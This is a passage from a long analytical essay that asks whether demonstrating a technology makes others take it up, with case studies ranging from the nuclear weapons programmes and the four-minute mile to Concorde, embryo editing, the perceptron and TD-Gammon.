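| France | 1955 | February 1960 | about 5 | 1954 | about 6 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | about 1955 | about 9 |

How long each country took depends heavily on the choice of start date. If the American programme began with Roosevelt's approval in 1941 and the Soviet one with Stalin's decree in 1945, the two took almost the same time. The British figure of eleven years includes the period from 1943 when Britain had merged its work into the American Manhattan Project. No later country built a bomb faster than the Americans, whichever start dates are used.

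The later programmes might have taken even longer without the news, so this does not show that it was useless. But knowing that a bomb was possible did not relieve their shortages or solve their technical problems. In 1945 the Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States and did not know where it would find its uranium. Khariton's search party then found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The physicists had planned to finish in two and a half years, according to Weapons and Warfare, but trouble with the reactor that made plutonium, one of the two materials used in bombs, delayed the test by eighteen months. Britain had its own shortages, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff.

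Knowing that the bomb worked helped other countries avoid some of the search for a workable approach. The Americans had not known which approach would work, so they developed two bomb materials and two designs in parallel. In 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project that named both materials. Later programmes could therefore start with one material and one design. They could do so partly because the US had disclosed its methods, since a country that knew only that a bomb had exploded would not have known which materials to use. Historians disagree about how much the Soviet Union narrowed its search. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that it pursued fewer approaches in parallel and concentrated first on plutonium, whereas Holloway says that it pursued every path, as the Americans had. Both could be right if it started with one approach and soon added the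 others.

The hydrogen bomb provides better evidence that knowing a weapon works helps other countries build it faster. It uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion, and serious doubts about whether early designs could work helped to delay the American one. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, the United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear one. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. Three of the four followers were quicker, as one would expect if the first success had removed a real doubt. However, these intervals are measured between tests, so the American seven years include time before the government had committed to building a hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that the difference may also arise because the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb depends less on practical skill.

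### Tacit knowledge and the idea of "uninventing" the bomb

The practical skill they have in mind is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing something or by working beside those who can, and which written accounts do not convey. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator invented at Berkeley. The Berkeley group published many papers about it, but laboratories elsewhere often could not build one until they hired someone who had trained at Berkeley.

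*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that bomb-making depends on tacit skill. Unlike documents, skills are lost when the people who have them die, unless others have learned them first. If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skills could disappear. Anyone who then wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it, even with complete archives, so nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense".

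The first evidence is that the original physicists badly underestimated the work. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the material was available. The first plan for the laboratory, in 1942, provided for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had thought trivial.

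They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer models were approximations, and that using them well took judgement built up over years of designs and tests. It takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer, according to Dennis, and the United States had only about fifty such people at the height of the Cold War. Some interviewees had a reason to say this, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing, but those who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered.

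The third body of evidence is the history of the later programmes. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Khariton's Soviet team decided to copy it and still needed four years. Officials questioned Khariton's request for 70 people for the design laboratory, but he ended up needing many times that number. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory in the hope of avoiding "all the laborious Los Alamos work". In 1944 British planners had expected a staff of under 400 for all atomic research. By 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and its bomb differed from the American one it had set out to copy.

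Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents from its founding in 1952, and its first two tests failed. But its designers were deliberately trying something new, so the failures are weak evidence about whether documents are enough to copy an existing design. The other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against a strong version of their view. They also point out that every foreign programme had to produce its own bomb material as well as design a weapon, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Some of what the newcomers lacked may have been ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy or engineering.

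Their qualifications to the idea of uninvention matter more here. People can learn practical skills from civilian nuclear power, and a cruder route to a bomb might require less of that skill. Above all, they find it hard to imagine people ceasing to believe that nuclear weapons are possible, and they think this belief alone makes reinvention more likely. On their account, a pause in weapons work could not erase the fact Wiener cared about, which is that a bomb can be built. Knowing this would prompt people to start again and help them concentrate their efforts, but they would still have to relearn the craft.

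### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, which looks like a direct test of how much a newcomer could do without help. It was named for whichever country might next acquire the bomb. The laboratory asked physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started, Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They were allowed unclassified computer support, and the committee that monitored them communicated only in writing so that its members' reactions couldn't give anything away. Managers expected the work to take a year, but it took three, ending in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", an assessment of the design on paper.

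The National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified documents, presents the experiment as a success, as did officials at the time. James Frank, the Livermore scientist who edited the report, told the participants afterwards that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. However, the government has removed nearly all the technical conclusions from the released text. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found that the unredacted lines of the laboratory's critique cast doubt on the designers' confidence in the expected yield. He concluded that nobody can say for sure that the design was a flop, but that there is no evidence that it was a success. Documents released since then show that Frank called the experiment a success in his briefings, but they don't include figures that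 an outsider could check.

The experiment weakens the idea that a newcomer must learn the basic design from people who have already built a bomb. But even a complete success would not refute most of the tacit knowledge argument, because the three physicists only designed a bomb on paper. They did not have to produce the material, which would probably be the main expense according to the report, or make and assemble the parts. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists would have managed the design, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

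The participants' own explanation is relevant to Wiener's claim. They compared themselves with the scientists of wartime Los Alamos, who had more people, far more experience and a stronger motive. Their own advantages, they wrote, were "knowing that a bomb could be built" and a large literature published since 1945. They had both from the start, so the experiment cannot show how much each one helped. To measure the effect of knowing, Livermore would have needed a second group of physicists who had the same literature but did not know whether a bomb was possible, and no such physicists existed in 1964.

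### What the spies make impossible to know

Soviet espionage, if anything, strengthens the case that a public demonstration has an effect of its own. Spies had told Moscow since 1941 that the British thought a bomb feasible, but this led to just a small project. The crash programme came only after the bomb had been used. Secret intelligence was easier to doubt than an explosion reported around the world, and Beria did doubt it. However, the threat the bomb posed may explain much of the demonstration's effect on the Soviet decision.

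Khariton's team received the news and a description of the bomb within months of each other, so the four years it took to build one reflect the effect of both. Khariton said that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the volume of experiments, because his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and tests. He had reason to play down how much a spy had helped him, but the size of the programme he had to build supports his claim. Holloway thinks that the Soviet Union had the physicists to build a bomb without the intelligence, only more slowly. If that is right, the project would have taken at least about four years with the news alone. How long it would have taken without the news remains unknown.

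No other country offers a clean test either. The British had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. The French had no such design experience and, as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could find, copied no earlier weapon, but some of their scientists had worked on bomb materials during the war. The Soviet Union gave China a reactor and trained thousands of its engineers, although the Soviet weapons designers who visited said so little that the Chinese remembered them as "mute monks". Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that nearly every successful nuclear state had sent scientists abroad for training in the early years of its programme. France comes closest to Wiener's imagined rival, a capable country that knew a bomb was possible and had to work out much of how to build one itself. It decided to build a bomb nine years after Hiroshima and then took five or six years to do so.

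## Which demonstrated technologies were taken up, and which were left?

The history of the atomic bomb is a poor guide to how people respond to a demonstration when they are free to do something else, because governments that wanted a bomb would pay almost anything for one. Popular writers' favorite example comes from athletics, where following the leader requires few resources and officials time everyone.

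### The four-minute mile

On 6 May 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, finishing in 3 minutes 59.4 seconds. In the popular story, everybody had thought this was impossible until Bannister did it, and then many other runners did it too. Some versions claim that 24 did so within a year.

Science of Running's *The Roger Bannister Effect* (2017) gives much lower numbers. Only the Australian John Landy also ran a mile in under four minutes in the rest of the 1954 season. Three more runners did so in 1955, all in the same race, and the total reached ten within two and a half years. According to BMJ Group's summary of a study of these athletes' lifespans, the first 200 took until 1974. The rate was therefore about four new runners a year at first and about eleven a year afterwards. If Bannister's run had given belief to runners who were already fast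 enough and lacked only that, the rate should have been highest straight after it.

The world record also gives little support to the story:

| Date | Runner | Time |
|---|---|---|
| May 1913 | John Paul Jones | 4:14.4 |
| August 1923 | Paavo Nurmi | 4:10.4 |
| August 1937 | Sydney Wooderson | 4:06.4 |
| July 1942 | Gunder Hägg | 4:06.2 |
| July 1945 | Gunder Hägg | 4:01.4 |
| May 1954 | Roger Bannister | 3:59.4 |
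| June 1954 | John Landy | 3:58.0 |
| July 1957 | Derek Ibbotson | 3:57.2 |
| August 1958 | Herb Elliott | 3:54.5 |

Between 1913 and 1945 the mile record fell by 13 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds a year. At that rate, somebody would have beaten four minutes in early 1949, about five years before Bannister did. The same trend gives 3:56.1 for August 1958, when Elliott ran 1.6 seconds faster. A straight line is a crude model, but most of the rapid improvement after 1954 looks like catching up with the earlier trend.

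The Second World War explains the delay better than a lack of belief does. Sweden was neutral, so Hägg and his rival Arne Andersson could keep racing while most other countries' athletes could not. Officials banned both men soon after the war for accepting money. Records at other distances followed the same pattern of pause and recovery. Hägg had been the first man to run 5,000 metres in under 14 minutes, and nobody beat his time for 12 years. The record then fell by 20 seconds between 1954 and 1956, although no one had just broken a famous barrier at that distance.

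Science of Running also compares the mile with the 1,500 metres, a slightly shorter race with no similar round-number barrier. A four-minute mile is equivalent to about 3:42 over 1,500 metres. If fear of the four-minute mark had been holding milers back, the 1,500-metre record should have dropped below that time well before 1954. But it stayed at 3:43.0 from 1944 to 1954, though two more runners equalled it. The figures for 1954 are less useful because timekeepers recorded that year's new 1,500-metre records during mile races.

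Landy's improvement is the best evidence on the other side. His fastest mile before Bannister's run was 4:02.0, according to Today I Found Out's *The Quest for the Four Minute Mile*, and 46 days after it he ran four seconds faster. But in that race he had stronger competition from Chris Chataway, who had helped to pace Bannister, so we can't tell from Landy's case alone how much of the improvement came from Bannister's example and how much from the competition.

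The Christian Science Monitor's *A mile and a milestone* reports that elite runners and track experts generally expected Bannister, Landy or the American Wes Santee to run a four-minute mile, although EBSCO, a reference publisher, says many sceptics remained. A passage quoted in a reply to the forum post *The 4 minute mile effect* says that sportswriters invented the idea that experts thought it impossible, and that Bannister debunked this in his 1955 memoir. The recovery from the war can explain any apparent effect of his run on the records, though a small effect on a few leading runners could have gone undetected. One would expect little or no effect from a success that most of the competitors already believed was close.

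### Doubted flights and public flights

Powered flight is a better test, because for several years many people did not believe the Wright brothers had flown. Orville and Wilbur Wright made four flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. The longest lasted 59 seconds, and five local people watched. By October 1905 the brothers could stay up for more than half an hour over a field in Ohio. They then stopped flying until May 1908 because they wanted to sell the machine before anyone could copy it.

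The Wrights' earlier gliders had already influenced Europeans. In April 1903 Octave Chanute, an engineer who corresponded with the brothers, described the gliders to the Aéro-Club de France in Paris. French enthusiasts began building similar ones, and in 1904 two wealthy backers offered 50,000 francs for the first flight around a one-kilometre circuit. Europeans were much more suspicious of the later reports of powered flight. In 1906 the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* said the brothers had either flown or lied.

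European builders meanwhile followed their own designs. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in November 1906, and Henri Farman won a prize for flying a circuit in January 1908. The Wrights had first flown a full circle in September 1904, more than three years before Farman. They had better control because they could twist the wings to bank into a turn, while Farman had to skid round with his rudder. Chanute had described this wing-warping in print, but French builders mostly left it out or used it poorly. Robert Esnault-Pelterie tried it on a glider in 1904 and decided it was unsafe.

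On 8 August 1908 Wilbur Wright flew in public near Le Mans. The flight lasted less than two minutes, but French aviators watched him bank and turn smoothly, and several admitted that he had beaten them. That autumn Farman fitted ailerons, hinged flaps that control banking. Louis Blériot used the Wrights' method, wing-warping, on the aeroplane in which he crossed the English Channel in July 1909. A month later more than twenty pilots flew at an air meeting in Reims.

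European aviation was already improving quickly before the demonstration. Farman had stayed up for about 20 minutes in July 1908, a month before Wilbur flew in France. The demonstration's clearest effect was on method, since builders afterwards paid much more attention to controlling aircraft in flight. They may have done so because they now believed the Wrights or because they had watched how the aircraft moved, and the public flights gave them both reasons at once. But Chanute's description of the method had been available for five years with little effect, which suggests that publishing a method may do little until people believe it works.

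### A submarine reactor becomes the standard

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool its fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors are now of this type, but other types generated electricity first. An experimental American reactor cooled by liquid metal lit a few bulbs in December 1951. The Soviet Union connected a graphite reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956. The first large civilian light-water plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started only in December 1957.

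The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), explains the success of light-water reactors by increasing returns, the process behind lock-in. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and did extensive work on the light-water design. The submarine *Nautilus* went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955, and the same naval organisation then built the Shippingport power station from a design it had begun for an aircraft carrier. By the time electricity companies were ready to buy reactors, light water had experienced engineers and suppliers that its rivals lacked.

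The American government also paid for much of the development. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 per cent of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. On average, the commission spent around 40 per cent of its research budget on power reactors. At a constant 40 per cent, that would be 8 per cent of all federal research spending just after the war and 4 per cent by the early 1960s, though not all of it went to light-water reactors. The government also limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. The *Innovation Pathway Study* estimates that by 2005 this protection had been worth at least as much as the commission's research on civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972, but describes such estimates as highly uncertain.

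From 1963, American manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water nuclear plants at fixed prices and lost a great deal of money on them. The sales misled buyers by seeming to demonstrate that the reactors were cheaper than they were, and helped bring in further orders. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in favour of light water in 1969.

There is better evidence that the Navy's early choice shaped the industry than that the industry ended up with the wrong reactor. Cowan describes light water as a design that people consider inferior, but engineers never had as much money for the alternatives or as much practice with them, so nobody knows how good they would have become. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well, while Britain's second generation of gas-cooled stations ran into long delays. *Nautilus* showed that one design worked, and the Navy and the rest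 of the government paid to keep developing it. The demonstration alone would probably have had much less effect.

### Two rushes to the laboratory

Twice in the late 1980s, physicists set aside their work to pursue an astonishing result. The two episodes are useful to compare because they happened close together and cost similar amounts.

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is very cold. Before 1986 the best material needed cooling to about 23 kelvin, or 23 degrees above absolute zero. In September 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, of IBM's laboratory in Zurich, published evidence that a copper-based ceramic became superconducting at around 30 kelvin. Earlier claims of this sort had come to nothing, and few people reacted. Researchers rushed into the field around December, after a group at the University of Tokyo confirmed the result.

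In early 1987 teams in Houston and Alabama found a related ceramic that superconducts at about 93 kelvin. It could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77 kelvin, so experiments and possible products became much less expensive. On 18 March physicists packed a New York hotel for a session of 51 short talks that lasted until after three in the morning. Almost any laboratory could join in, since making a sample took common chemicals, a grinder and a furnace. Because the new materials were real, the rush didn't end abruptly but slowed over several years, as engineers found that the ceramics were brittle and hard to make into wire, and theorists failed to agree on why they superconduct. Research continues, and manufacturers now make superconducting tape for powerful magnets.

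Cold fusion began with a press conference at the University of Utah on 23 March 1989. Two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, said they had fused atomic nuclei at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water between metal electrodes, one of them palladium. They claimed the apparatus gave out more heat than chemistry could explain. If they were right, it might have become a nearly limitless source of energy. Within days, laboratories around the world were trying to repeat the experiment, many of them working from news reports because no full scientific paper was available.

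Some early results seemed to support the Utah claim. On 10 April researchers at Texas A&M University announced excess heat, and a group at Georgia Tech announced neutrons, particles that fusion should produce. The Georgia Tech group withdrew its claim within days after finding that its detector responded to heat. At an American Physical Society meeting in Baltimore in early May, a team from the California Institute of Technology reported finding nothing and criticised the Utah measurements. Britain's Harwell laboratory, whose staff had consulted Fleischmann, abandoned its attempt in June. In November a panel advising the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was not persuasive. For most laboratories the rush had lasted about three months. A small community continued the research, and Utah funded a cold fusion institute that closed in 1991.

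Failed replications can end a rush quickly because they accumulate. Suppose a physicist gave cold fusion an even chance of being real, and thought that a competent laboratory would detect a real effect six times in ten. Five independent failures multiply the odds by

$$0.4^5 \approx 0.01,$$

which brings the probability down to about 1 per cent. Supporters replied that the failures were not independent, because the laboratories might all have used unsuitable palladium or stopped too early. That reply weakens the calculation, but it didn't explain why the missing neutrons had not harmed anybody in the Utah laboratory. By conventional physics, fusion at the claimed power would have produced a lethal dose.

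Outsiders could not have distinguished the superconductivity claim from the cold fusion claim by how many laboratories rushed to work on each. The superconductivity rush began after one independent confirmation, and the cold fusion rush began before any. It makes sense to test even a claim that is probably false when the test is cheap and the possible reward is huge. A rush into a field is therefore evidence that people think a claim is worth checking, but only the results of those checks can show whether a capability exists.

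### An airliner that worked and did not pay

Two aircraft showed convincingly that supersonic passenger flight was feasible. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew in December 1968, and the British-French Concorde followed in March 1969. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from January 1976 to October 2003. Only 14 of the 20 Concordes built entered airline service, and no other manufacturer followed with its own supersonic airliner.

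The race to build supersonic airliners began years before any of them flew. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in November 1962. President Kennedy announced an American programme the following June, just after Pan American World Airways had taken options on Concorde. He was responding to a promise, as sociologists of expectations would predict. Congress stopped funding the American airliner in March 1971, two years after Concorde had shown that such an aircraft could fly.

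Concorde's flights had not removed the main objections to supersonic airliners. The plane carried about 100 passengers and burned roughly as much fuel on a crossing as a Boeing 747 carrying several times as many. Its sonic boom made flights over populated land unpopular, and the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. Oil prices rose sharply that year. Most of the airlines that had taken options on Concorde gave them up. Building a rival would have cost billions, and other manufacturers had good evidence from Concorde that they would not get the money back.

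In 2026 no airline flies passengers at supersonic speed. An American company, Boom Supersonic, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025 but has not yet flown an airliner. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land and replace it with limits on noise. That October, NASA first flew the X-59, which is designed to soften the sonic boom. Investors have known since 1969 that a supersonic airliner can fly, and these efforts all address the old obstacles of noise, law and cost.

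### Edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. This was heritable genome editing, since the girls could pass the changes on to their children. A third child with edited DNA was born in 2019.

Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment at once. He had exposed healthy children to unknown risks, even though there were established ways to prevent a father from passing on HIV. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Denis Rebrikov in Moscow, the one scientist who openly proposed to follow him soon afterwards, did not get permission. In the United States, Congress had already barred the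 drug regulator from considering applications for such trials.

The demonstration therefore made access harder in China. It also did little to recommend the technique. He Jiankui's own data suggested that some cells had received different edits from others, and he had not reproduced the natural mutation he was aiming for. The experiment showed that edited embryos could survive to birth, but not that the procedure was safe or had made anybody healthier.

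Low demand may also explain the lack of followers, alongside law and ethics. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so few would need embryo editing. But developers moved quickly where the rules allowed them to use the same tool. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits a patient's blood-forming cells without changing the DNA their children inherit. That treatment was legal and also had many waiting patients, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules.

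Interest in editing embryos has since revived. In 2025 several scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, while new American companies, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to research it. Most countries with rules on heritable editing still forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Eight years after He Jiankui's announcement, no other team has publicly claimed a birth from an edited embryo.

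### Are people able to decline a valuable technology?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues against the idea that people must sooner or later build whatever they can. She lists technologies that people have slowed or avoided because of worries about safety or ethics, including human genome editing, nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) and many kinds of medical research. The US drug regulator, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. She notes that countries have largely avoided modifying human genes, even though they had no explicit agreement to abstain and doing it might have made them more competitive.

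Grace also points out that small obstacles can delay a valuable technology that nobody opposes. Penicillin was eventually a great success, but after Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould had affected his bacteria, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the start of that period.

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, then looked at some of these cases more closely. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* sets a stricter test than Grace's list, counting a case only if someone expected to gain substantially from a technology and held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the project has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers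 to test vaccines. It includes human genetic engineering only as a plausible case that the group has not examined.

Research on geoengineering grew sharply after scientists came to see the subject as more acceptable, without any new proof of feasibility. Climate scientists had long treated it as taboo. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Opponents have still prevented even small outdoor experiments, partly by arguing that nobody has shown them to be safe, and the lack of experiments leaves that question open.

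Nuclear power, by contrast, was taken up rapidly and then restrained. At first, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of building a plant by a steady fraction. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs and reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. It also suggests that regulators lean towards refusal because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

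The main weakness of these examples, which AI Impacts itself raises, is that a technology can be worth a great deal to society but very little to whoever would have to build it. Faster vaccine trials might have saved many thousands of lives during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from them. AI Impacts can't tell whether the financial incentive in its cases was closer to 10 billion dollars or a trillion. If it was small, people may have passed up these technologies for ordinary commercial reasons.

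Critics have made a similar complaint about some of the listed examples of technological restraint. Electric cars may have lost to petrol cars because of their batteries rather than public taste, and fusion research and space travel slowed when governments stopped paying for them. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* accepts that regulators held back nuclear power but doubts that they could do the same to AI. A company can train and release an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later, so politicians would find it harder to resist the economic benefits. These objections still leave Grace with the narrower but useful claim that showing something can be built does not compel anyone to build it, and that rules have stopped or slowed some projects that had willing backers.

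### What separates the cases

Whether a demonstrated technology was taken up depended mostly on whether others believed the demonstration, how much it cost to follow, what they expected to gain, and whether law and custom allowed it.

| Case | Credibility | Cost of following | Expected return | Law and norms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | low until 1908 | moderate | prizes, then sales | favourable | many builders, better control |
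| Light-water reactors | high | very high, with state support | high | favourable at first | a worldwide standard |
| High-temperature superconductors | high after replication | low | very high | favourable | a lasting field |
| Cold fusion | collapsed within months | low | very high if real | favourable | a brief rush |
| Supersonic airliners | high | very high | poor | unfavourable over land | no successors |
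| Heritable genome editing | partial | fairly low | uncertain | strongly unfavourable | no confirmed followers |

How credible a demonstration must be depends on how much it would cost to follow up. Laboratories could investigate cold fusion for a few weeks without believing in it, but an airliner or a power station is too expensive to build just to test a claim. An expensive technology needs a demonstration that persuades funders, and even then it needs either a likely return or a government willing to fund it without one. The Navy did this for light-water reactors. The British and French governments did it for Concorde, but the two governments could not make manufacturers in other countries expect a profit.

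Law and norms have the most effect when few people can do the work and officials can find them. Heritable editing needs an embryo laboratory, a fertility clinic and a pregnancy, all of which officials can trace. Restrictions also hold more easily when the return is small, so it is hard to tell how much the restrictions themselves achieved. Because the four conditions vary together across only six cases, nobody can work out how much each one matters. The table is mainly useful as a list of things to check before concluding that a demonstration caused what followed.

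### The demonstrations nobody remembers

These six cases are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. Writers remember the Wrights because an industry grew up after them. A working prototype that interested nobody is likely to be mentioned briefly, if at all. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, makes this point about abandoned technologies in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He lists dozens, including nuclear-powered aircraft, French hovertrains and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. He argues that later observers often assume such projects were never viable, even when they were abandoned because of politics, infighting or moral concern.

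This bias can be strong. Suppose other researchers take up 20 of 100 successful demonstrations, and historians mention 80 per cent of those 20 and 10 per cent of the rest. A reader of the histories will find 16 demonstrations that were taken up and 8 that were not, and may conclude that two-thirds of demonstrations are taken up, when the true rate is one in five.

Lists of technologies that people left alone have the opposite bias, because their compilers look for such cases. Choosing the sample before knowing the outcomes would avoid both biases. Krieger's study of drug development comes close, since it followed thousands of projects whether or not they succeeded. Historians of technology have no comparable register of prototypes, so they can use famous examples to show how a demonstration might redirect research, but not to estimate how often this happens.

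## Which AI demonstrations turned the field before large language models?

This bias affects the history of AI a little less, because several of its famous demonstrations had few followers. In the 1990s, programs reached the top level in backgammon and chess, yet most AI researchers kept working on other things. But a 2012 program that sorted photographs took only about a year to change how nearly everyone in its field worked. In 1958, reporters had expected a similar effect from the perceptron, a machine that learned to tell left from right.

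### The perceptron and the book about its limits

In July 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed the press in Washington a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reports that the program classified squares placed at random on the left or right of a field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy, which funded the project, expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

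The perceptron's real ability was much narrower. It treated two pictures as alike if they overlapped enough on its grid of sensors, so it could not match a square on the left with a square on the right. If Rosenblatt had scattered squares and triangles of similar size across the grid, the perceptron could not have told them apart.

A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 if it isn't. After a mistake it adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt showed that this procedure finds suitable weights in a finite number of steps, provided that any exist. For some easy-looking tasks none do. In "exclusive or", the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, which requires

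$$w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad \theta \ge 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta.$$

If both weights exceed a threshold that is zero or more, their sum must exceed it too, so no weights can meet all four conditions. An extra layer of units between input and output solves the problem, but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train a network with several layers of adjustable weights.

The perceptron attracted other researchers. Rosenblatt persuaded a group at the Stanford Research Institute to work on similar machines. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, critics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who argued that the effort had been largely wasted, later wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with the model. Rosenblatt published the design in the same year as the press demonstration, so it is unclear whether these groups were responding to the demonstration or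 to the published design.

In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what single-layer perceptrons cannot compute. In the popular account, it ended neural network research for more than a decade. Minsky encouraged this view in 1981 by saying that several thousand papers had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those".

The dates don't fit that account well. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had been trying to train networks with several adjustable layers, and he told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1966 the group had moved to adaptive antennas and filters, where its learning rule worked well. The SRI group's funding ran out in 1966, and the group took up robotics using symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. Rosenblatt carried on until his death in 1971,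 but Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the Office of Naval Research, said that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out. These recollections date from more than twenty years later, but Widrow's goes against his own interest, since he blames his group's failure rather than his critics.

The perceptron's limits were also already known. A review article had used exclusive or to illustrate them in 1961, and Rosenblatt's 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems. *Perceptrons* therefore mostly confirmed a decline already under way. Its arguments may still have contributed to that decline, because Minsky had been making them at conferences since the late 1950s, and Olazaran thinks they were having an effect by the mid-1960s.

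The book probably did more to keep researchers from coming back. Its proofs covered only single-layer networks, and its pessimism about deeper ones was a judgement, but many readers treated its conclusions about both as settled. Funding also discouraged a return. The Office of Naval Research could offer about 40,000 or 50,000 dollars, while the defence research agency ARPA could spend millions and had chosen symbolic AI. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official reading of the debate resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and its institutions. Papert retold the story as a mock fairy tale, reproduced in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, in which a jealous sister science wants "Lord DARPA" and his research funds to herself.

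Europe offers a rough comparison, because research on neural networks stayed relatively strong there in the 1970s, although it leaned towards neurobiology and psychology. The proofs applied equally in both places, so the deeper decline in the United States must have been partly due to funding and institutions. Interest revived in the 1980s, after researchers popularised back-propagation, a way of training several layers by passing the error backwards through the network.

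### A backgammon program that taught itself

Gerald Tesauro of IBM used a multilayer network for TD-Gammon, which first played leading backgammon players in late 1991 and made its public debut in 1992. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains how it learned by playing against itself. The network estimates the likely result of a position. After each roll of the dice, the program scores every legal move and plays the best one, then adjusts its weights by

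$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at move $t$, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and the gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ measures how much each weight affected the estimate at move $k$. The program learns from the difference between one estimate and the next, without waiting for the result. The parameter $\lambda$ determines how far back the correction reaches. If it is 0.7, an estimate from five moves earlier receives 17 per cent as much correction as the latest one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

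The weights started random, and early games could last thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the piece positions was about as strong as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. Adding hand-designed descriptions of the board made it much stronger. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, and version 2.1 lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

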